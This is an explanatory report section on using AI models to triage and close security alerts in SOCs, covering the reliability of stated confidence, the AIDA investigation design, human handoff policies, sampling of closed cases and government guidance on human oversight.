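### What a language model's confidence measures

The classifiers above calculate their confidence from internal scores. A language model usually writes its confidence as part of the answer, the same way it writes the explanation.

*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) tested whether stated confidence shows which verdicts to trust, using 1,500 emails, 49% of them phishing. It compared three language models with Jev, a model that returns only a decision and a confidence value. Each system received the sender, the subject line and a few facts such as the number of spelling errors, but not the message itself. Accuracy ranged from 73% to 80%.

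| System | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of phishing and the outcome, which is 1 for phishing and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who gave every email a 49% chance of being phishing would score 0.25 without reading any of them, so Llama's confidence carried little information and Jev's a moderate amount. Gaps of 16 to 22 points are far too large for a closing rule that depends on telling a 1% risk from a 5% risk. The test is a weak guide to real mail filters because it withheld the message text, ran each system once and used public data with undocumented labelling.

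Results from related tasks are worse. In *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026), language models diagnosed faults in recordings of Wi-Fi traffic, and 71% of their stated confidences were exactly 0.95. Ranking by confidence placed a case that needed review below one that didn't in only 57% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) asked models to tell real images from synthetic ones that someone might submit as legal evidence. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 and 29% of the time at level 7. People in the study gave lower confidence on average.

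Training can also make the stated confidence meaningless. Every triage model that Canale fine-tuned stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, because the training examples all contained that number. A rule that closes alerts only at 0.9 or above could not separate these models' reliable verdicts from their unreliable ones. Canale suggests calculating confidence from the probability the model assigns to its verdict, instead of using the number the model writes, but did not test this.

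In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) of Google DeepMind offers a possible explanation for the poor results. Models answered general knowledge and exam questions and stated their confidence. Each model then saw its own answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". In the four models that answered without extended reasoning, a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one 51% to 68% of the time. Stated confidence usually predicted whether the model would give its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by up to 26 percentage points. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern.

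If this holds for alerts, 95% confidence in a closure mainly means that the model would close the alert again if asked. That would fit the ALERT-BENCH results, in which agents that reviewed their own decisions introduced more errors than they corrected.

Kumaran found that token probabilities, the probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer, separate right answers from wrong ones better, between 62% and 80% of the time. But many products don't reveal them, and they can also be badly calibrated. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025), GPT-4o extracted facts such as the attacker's name from 350 reports on hacking campaigns. Its token probabilities had a calibration error between 0.13 and 0.28, depending on the kind of fact. Fine-tuning reduced the error for software flaws but increased it for the other three kinds,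 in one case from 0.25 to 0.48.

A model may also fail to act on the doubt it reports. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that the models' stated confidence rightly stayed the same, since a penalty doesn't change whether an answer is right, but that they failed to abstain when that confidence implied they should. Separate software therefore has to compare a triage model's stated probability with the threshold for review, because telling the model that a missed attack is as bad as 100 reviews is not enough.

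### Why past calibration can stop holding

A classifier that is well calibrated on one mix of cases can be miscalibrated on another. Ryan and colleagues tested models on about ten harmless packages for each malicious one, but they estimate that the ratio on the PyPI registry is 73 to one. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated at ten to one and calls a package malicious with 90% confidence. In the test, the odds that it is right are 9 to 1. On the registry, harmless packages are 7.3 times as common relative to malicious ones, so the odds fall to 9 / 7.3, or about 1.2 to 1, which is a 55% chance of being right.

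For closures, the dangerous change is an increase in attacks. If one kind of alert usually has a 0.5% chance of being an attack when the AI closes it, and a new campaign makes such attacks ten times as common, the chance rises to nearly 5%. The AI's stated confidence stays the same, so a rule that closes alerts when the stated chance of an attack is below 1% keeps closing alerts that it should now escalate.

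Even without any such change, a threshold set on one period can miss its target in the next. Canale set alert thresholds on three simulated companies, aiming for at most ten false alarms a day, and applied them to seven others generated by the same software. Each of the better detection systems exceeded that limit at two to four of the seven companies. Unfamiliar attacks caused a much larger failure. Detection rules that Canale had tuned on 16 attack types found 85% of those attacks but only 22% of attacks from ten types written afterwards.

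Calibration gives even less protection against an attacker who chooses the input. Suppose a classifier closes 1,000 alerts with 99% confidence and is wrong about ten. The 99% is correct on average, but an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. If the ten missed attacks share a trait, such as a plausible note about an emergency repair, an attacker who discovers that trait can include it in every attempt. The classifier will still assign 99% confidence to those alerts and be wrong every time. More past data would not fix this, because the attacker chooses inputs based on how the classifier behaves.

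Missing logs have a similar effect without an attacker. Suppose that 5% of a certain kind of alert are attacks, and that an attack leaves a telltale record in the logs 95% of the time, while harmless activity never does. If the logs are complete and the record is absent, the chance of an attack is

(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.3%

Suppose an alert has a 5% chance of being a real attack, and a log search finds no record of one. If the log feed is working, the missing record could lower that chance enough to close the alert under a 1% threshold. If the feed has failed, the record would be missing whether or not there was an attack, so the chance is still 5%. A model that receives the same empty search result in both cases will give the same confidence, even though it should escalate the alert when the feed has failed.

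The agents in ALERT-BENCH made this kind of mistake when they closed most attack alerts after empty searches. Empty searches changed their closure rate on harmless alerts by at most 2.8 percentage points, so their records on those alerts would not have revealed the problem. Tsegai and colleagues also found three attack alerts whose log line was identical to one from harmless activity, apart from its time and process number. A model that sees only such a line has no basis for high confidence in either verdict.

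## How should the AI hand cases over to people?

An AI's stated confidence is a poor guide to which of its verdicts are wrong, so a SOC that lets AI close alerts needs another way to decide when to involve people. It has to decide which cases analysts see, what they receive with each one, what order the cases arrive in, and how someone will check the cases the AI closed. The best evidence on which cases to hand over comes from two systems published in October and November 2026. The evidence on the other decisions is thinner.

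### AIDA needs more evidence to close an alert than to escalate it

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA after seeing agents close attack alerts because searches had returned nothing. AIDA divides an investigation into four steps, and each step adds to a shared record that later steps cannot overwrite.

1. **Evidence gathering.** A language model called the Strategist chooses what to look up, and an ordinary program runs up to five searches per round. The program records whether each search found something, found nothing or failed to run.
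2. **A committed proposal.** The Strategist must propose a verdict and cite the evidence for it. If it has used up its searches, it has to propose one from what it already has.
3. **An independent challenge.** A separate call to the language model, the Adversary, receives the proposal and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence against the proposal and for missing information that could change the verdict.
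4. **A separate judgment.** A further call, the Judge, makes the decision. Escalation requires concrete evidence of malicious activity. Closure requires positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or an investigation complete enough to justify closing. The Judge can also order another round of searches, up to three rounds in total.

In one test case, an employee's mail account logged in seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist proposed "attack" with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins and no outside address, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

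AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) among the 1,247 alerts in ALERT-BENCH. The best of the five simpler agents using the same model, GPT-4.1, missed 91. AIDA escalated 18.4% of all alerts, or 218 attack alerts and 12 harmless ones. An investigation took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

Nearly all the benchmark's attack alerts came from two web-server rules. AIDA missed four of the five that came from other rules, including one of the two raised when the intruder gained administrator rights. The team also tuned AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recorded campaign.

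A second recorded scenario, with a stolen-data attack and fewer attack alerts, is therefore a better test. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms among 317 harmless ones. With so few attack alerts, the true miss rate could be as high as about 25%. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only in the original alert, so it found nothing new. The Adversary and the Judge agreed to close the alert because they had the same incomplete evidence and cannot run searches.

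### Which parts of AIDA matter

The team removed parts of AIDA and tested each version on 300 alerts, 54 of them from attacks. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Version | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
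| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The complete system missed as many attack alerts as the Strategist alone and used more than five times as many tokens, but it raised fewer false alarms. Only the gain from adding the Judge to the other two roles was statistically significant.

The full run of 1,247 alerts fits this pattern. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist wanted to escalate. It never turned a proposed closure into an escalation, so the stricter standard for closing didn't catch any attacks the Strategist had missed. The standard may have helped earlier, because AIDA ran an average of 4.8 searches before a closure and 2.3 before an escalation. The Strategist also has instructions to treat an empty search as an unanswered question. The drop in missed attacks probably comes mostly from this more thorough searching, though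 the team didn't test the effect of searching separately.

AIDA also worked with Qwen3.5 9B, a much smaller open model that an organisation can run on its own hardware. Qwen matched GPT-4.1's error counts on the 300 alerts, with an F1 score of 0.95. Four other open models, including the two largest, scored between 0.10 and 0.78. Gemma 4 31B caught all 54 attack alerts but raised about 31 false alarms, a trade-off some SOCs would prefer. A SOC therefore can't tell from a model's size how well it will perform in this design.

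### A fixed policy that acts before the model

AIDA leaves every decision to a language model, but Canale restricted what the model may decide. In the restricted pipeline, detection rules send rare and severe signals straight to analysts. Conventional software combines the remaining signals into a risk score between 0 and 1 for each alert, and alerts scoring 0.9 or more also go straight to analysts. Gemini 4 reads the rest and can close an alert only by returning "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. All other alerts go to analysts.

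Canale ran the pipeline on three simulated company environments, then on three new ones generated after the design was fixed.

| | First three environments | Three new environments |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that raised an alert | 127 of 209 | 128 |
| Attacks that the model could dismiss | 25 | 23 |
| Attacks that the model did dismiss | 0 | 4 |
| Share of all attacks that reached analysts | 61% | 57% |
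| False positives per day | 5.8 | 5.8 |

In the first three environments, the same pipeline without the model raised 17.8 false positives a day, and Gemini 4 removed about two thirds of them. It also closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of an attack, but no attack disappeared as a result, because each had raised another alert. Across all six environments, the model dismissed 4 of the 48 attacks it could dismiss. When Canale let the model close any alert, Gemini 4 dismissed 12 of 39 attacks.

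The policy doesn't account for all of that difference. In one environment, Gemini 4 kept 37% of attacks when the software combined signals without linking related accounts and devices, and 67% when the software linked them and used better-tuned rules. False positives were the same in both cases. The limits on closing cases kept about four more attacks across the first three environments and added 2.5 false positives a day.

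The policy matters more when the model is bad. Canale's fine-tuned models always state a confidence of 0.9, so they always pass the confidence limit. One of them dismissed 15 of the 25 attacks left for it to classify, but the policy had already sent the other 102 attacks to analysts.

The pipeline did far worse on unfamiliar attacks. In the first three environments, it found 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types Canale had used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 (17%) of the types withheld from tuning. The 61% figure combines these two rates. Most of the withheld attacks raised no alert, so no handoff rule could have caught them. Canale's pipelines did even worse on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, a single source without the tables that link accounts to devices. There, they found the staged attacks only once within a limit of 100 false positives a day.

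The evidence thus supports a fixed policy for choosing which cases go to people, but so far only in simulation and from one researcher.

### Refusals, failures and empty searches

Failed searches, like refusals, should not count as clean results. The case for this rule is mostly logical, since nobody has published a measurement of its effect on missed attacks or workload. Cohen advises sending a refused file to static analysis, a sandbox or a person. Trying the automatic checks first seems sensible, because an attacker who can trigger refusals could otherwise fill the analysts' queue with them.

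There is better evidence for handing over cases in which a search finds no records. Simpler agents built on GPT-4.1 dismissed most attack alerts after empty searches. AIDA also missed 4 of the 10 attacks where at least one of its searches was empty, compared with 3 of the other 215.

Escalating every alert with an empty search would be far too broad, though. AIDA's investigations averaged 1.2 empty searches each, nearly all of them on harmless alerts, so analysts would receive a large share of the queue. A narrower rule would leave the question behind an empty search open until another search answers it or someone confirms that the searched log was working. AIDA's separate labels for empty and failed searches make this rule possible, but no experiment has isolated its effect.

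### What the analyst receives, and in what order

An analyst can check a verdict much faster when the evidence is attached. In an early test of the university SOC's assistant, a detection rule flagged a possible attack on a database. The assistant called the alert malicious because of the rule's name and the sender's reputation, and recommended isolating the machine. The analyst told it to look at the traffic itself. The supposed attack was a request for an image file whose name happened to contain "Reverse(1)", and the assistant changed its verdict to a likely false positive.

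After Banstola and colleagues added screenshots of the pages the assistant had consulted, analysts kept all the screenshots in 78 of the next 105 reports and some in 17 more. This suggests that analysts value such material, but it doesn't show that they caught more errors with it. Explanations without evidence may help little. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues of an explainable-AI tool in use. Analysts seldom consulted the tool, and it did not improve their accuracy.

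The handoff should also list what the AI did not check. AIDA's record does this when the Adversary names missing information, but Tsegai and colleagues haven't tested how analysts use the record. In the university study, analysts deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty on 26 of the 108 tickets before filing the report. Many deletions were probably justified, and on 12 tickets the analysts filled in missing facts about a device, user or message by hand. But a later reader of the report would not know that the question had ever been open. A SOC could keep the list of unchecked items in a separate field that the analyst has to respond to.

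The order of the queue matters when a team can't finish it. Canale calculated that a team opening only the ten highest-scored case files each day would find 46% of simulated attacks if the scoring linked related people and devices, and 25% if it used ordinary tuned rules.

Within a single case, the AI could show the analyst the evidence before the verdict. In Microsoft's email trial, analysts who saw a verdict that wrongly cleared an email missed more attacks than those who saw no verdict, which is a reason to try this. No published study has tested it in a SOC, and it would take up some of the time that a verdict saves.

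### Results from working SOCs

The evidence on AI assistants in working SOCs is mostly about time. In a pilot published in February 2026 as *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou processed eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with an assistant they had built. They report an average time saving of about 40%, while the times they list add up to a saving of 36%.

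The saving depended heavily on which method came first.

| Order | Tickets | Total time by hand | Total time with the assistant | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first | 4 | 63.6 minutes | 27.8 minutes | 56% |
| Assistant first | 4 | 41.6 minutes | 39.9 minutes | 4% |

Anyone handling a ticket for the second time already knows the answer, so the saving in the first row is too high and the saving in the second is too low. Eight tickets are too few to tell where the true saving falls between them.

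In the longer study of the same SOC, the three analysts who used the assistant most had median ticket times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes. The first had estimated that tickets took about 15 minutes by hand, and the second 10 to 20 minutes. The third had estimated 8 minutes for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones, so it is unclear whether that analyst got faster. The measured times include interruptions, and the estimates rely on the analysts' memory.

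Analysts mostly accepted a draft whole or wrote their own report. On 59 of the 108 tickets, the filed text was at least 95% similar to the assistant's, and on 28 it was less than 75% similar, where about 50% means a report written from scratch. Analysts changed the drafts less when they had written the assistant's instructions themselves. The median similarity was then 98%, compared with 70% under the original instructions. But the analysts who wrote instructions may also have been the most willing to use the drafts.

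Reports of larger savings include less information about errors. The pilot paper reports that AACT, the system trained on analysts' past decisions, cut the workload of a real SOC by more than 60%, but that figure doesn't count any attacks dismissed along with the work. The 2026 survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes a 2023 Microsoft trial in which 149 novices using its Security Copilot worked 26% faster and were 7% more accurate. Microsoft evaluated its own product, and the participants knew whether they had the assistant.

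None of these studies had an independent person recheck the closed cases, so they can't show whether saving time meant missing attacks.

### Sampling the closed cases

A SOC can look for wrong closures by having people reread a random sample. If a pile of N closures contains m missed attacks and a reviewer reads n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains none of the misses is roughly (1 − n/N) to the power m. Setting that chance to 5% gives the sample size:

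n ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/m))

If the AI closes 1,000 alerts a day and 0.7% of those closures are missed attacks, the rate for AIDA on ALERT-BENCH, it misses seven attacks a day. The table shows how many closures to sample for a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and how long the reviews take at ten minutes each.

| Period | Closures | Misses among them | Sample needed | Reviews per day | Analyst hours per day |
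|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1,000 | 7 | 348 | 348 | 58 |
| One week | 7,000 | 49 | about 415 | about 59 | about 10 |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 210 | about 425 | about 14 | about 2.4 |

Guaranteeing that reviewers find the problem within a day would take seven full-time analysts, while 14 reviews a day would almost certainly reveal it within a month. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every attack. If they catch only 85%, the lower end of the range that Begimher and colleagues estimate for experienced analysts under time pressure, the monthly sample must rise to about 500 cases, or 17 a day.

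Attacks are far more common on ALERT-BENCH than in most SOCs, so a real SOC's closed alerts would usually contain fewer misses, and finding one would take more reading. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, five of the 9,855 closures were missed attacks. A 95% chance of finding at least one of them would require rereading about 4,440 closures. Even if the check covered 30 days of closures, it would mean rereading about 195 a day, or more than 32 hours of work daily. Random sampling can reveal an agent that often misses attacks, but it is a slow way to check one that rarely does.

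Existing quality checks use much smaller samples. *How to measure SOC quality* (Peters and Hencinski, 2021) describes how the security company Expel inspected the work of its human analysts. Each day, an inspector reviewed a random 20 of about 500 alerts against a fixed checklist, following an industrial sampling standard, and the day passed if no more than four had defects. If 0.7% of decisions were missed attacks, the sample would include one on about 13% of days. If 10% of decisions were defective, the day would still pass 96% of the time. The scheme is useful for spotting sloppy procedure, which was much of its purpose, but it would seldom catch rare misses.

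Intezer's analysts evaluate a random 5% of all the alerts its AI system processes, according to *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* (Tevet, 2025). In the example with 1,000 closures a day, a 5% sample would include at least one miss in about 92% of weeks.

The reviewer should not see the AI's verdict, and a SOC could mix in some escalated cases so that the reviewer can't guess the verdict. This rule is based on the email trial. No study has compared blind and open review of cases an AI has closed.

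Planting attacks is an easier way to check how often the AI misses them, because the SOC knows the right answer in advance. An agent that misses 3.1% of attack alerts has a 95% chance of missing at least one of about 95 planted ones. Canale recommends running simulated attacks every night as a regression test. But a SOC plants attacks that it already knows how to imitate, and Canale's pipeline detected familiar attack types at five times the rate of unfamiliar ones. Randomly sampling real closures can reveal attacks that nobody thought to simulate.

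### What governments advise

The most specific official advice is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It covers AI agents in general and not only those in SOCs. The text published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre includes these recommendations:

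- The people who design or operate a system should decide when it needs human approval, and should not leave that decision to the agent.
- An agent should not carry out a high-impact action without prior approval.
- By default, an agent should stop and escalate to a person when it is uncertain.
- An organisation should classify an agent's actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

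The first recommendation matches Canale's design, where fixed rules determine which cases go to analysts. The third helps only if the system detects the uncertainty by some means other than the model's stated confidence.

Applying the guidance to alert closures takes some judgment, because its examples of high-impact actions are system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. Closing an alert changes nothing on the network and anyone can reopen it, but a wrong closure often goes unnoticed. Under the agencies' criteria, a SOC could reasonably classify closing a routine scanning alert as low-risk and closing an alert about administrator rights as high-impact.

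NIST, the US standards agency, has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile, and the preliminary draft was open for comment until 30 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, its part on using AI for defence stresses human oversight as a way to comply with laws and regulations. Neither document gives an acceptable miss rate or a sample size, so a SOC has to set its own.

### Does review bring back the backlog?

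Organisations adopt AI triage because people can't read all the alerts. If a person has to approve every closure, the SOC still has a backlog. Expel faced the same problem when checking its analysts' work, since having a second analyst review each of its 33 daily investigations would have taken too much of the team's time.

One reply is that selective review takes only a small part of that time. If AIDA had the same error rates as on ALERT-BENCH in a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, 50 of them from attacks, it would escalate about 48 attack alerts and 117 harmless ones. Reviewing those would take 27 or 28 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 for all 10,000. The error rates may not hold elsewhere, but even with ten times as many false alarms, analysts would read less than an eighth of the alerts.

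Review also delays containment, which means cutting off an attacker's access. Canale measured this tradeoff in a simulated company. A person who reviewed every alert contained 32 attacks at a median of 28.7 minutes and did 76 reviews a day. Automatic containment based on the model's verdicts contained 17 attacks at a median of 8.9 minutes, with six reviews a day, but 2 of its 16 daily actions hit harmless activity. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases where confidence is high and a mistake would do little damage. The 70 extra reviews a day were useful here, since human review contained nearly twice as many attacks.

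More review can also mean fewer detected attacks, depending on what people review. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models analysts who check a system's alerts and dismiss those they consider false, wrongly dismissing one real attack in ten. When analysts could check alerts equal to 12% of the volume, the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless activity that led to action) was 12.6% and the system detected 97.1% of attacks. When they checked everything, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.7%, but their wrong dismissals reduced detection to 88.5%.

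Those losses follow from the model's assumption that a reviewer can only dismiss an alert. Reviewing cases the AI has closed can only raise detection, because a person can reopen a case but can't lose an attack the AI has already dismissed. Reviewing escalated cases mostly removes false alarms. A SOC that is short of analysts but worried about missed attacks could therefore send some escalated cases straight to containment when the action is easy to undo, and use the time saved to review closed cases.
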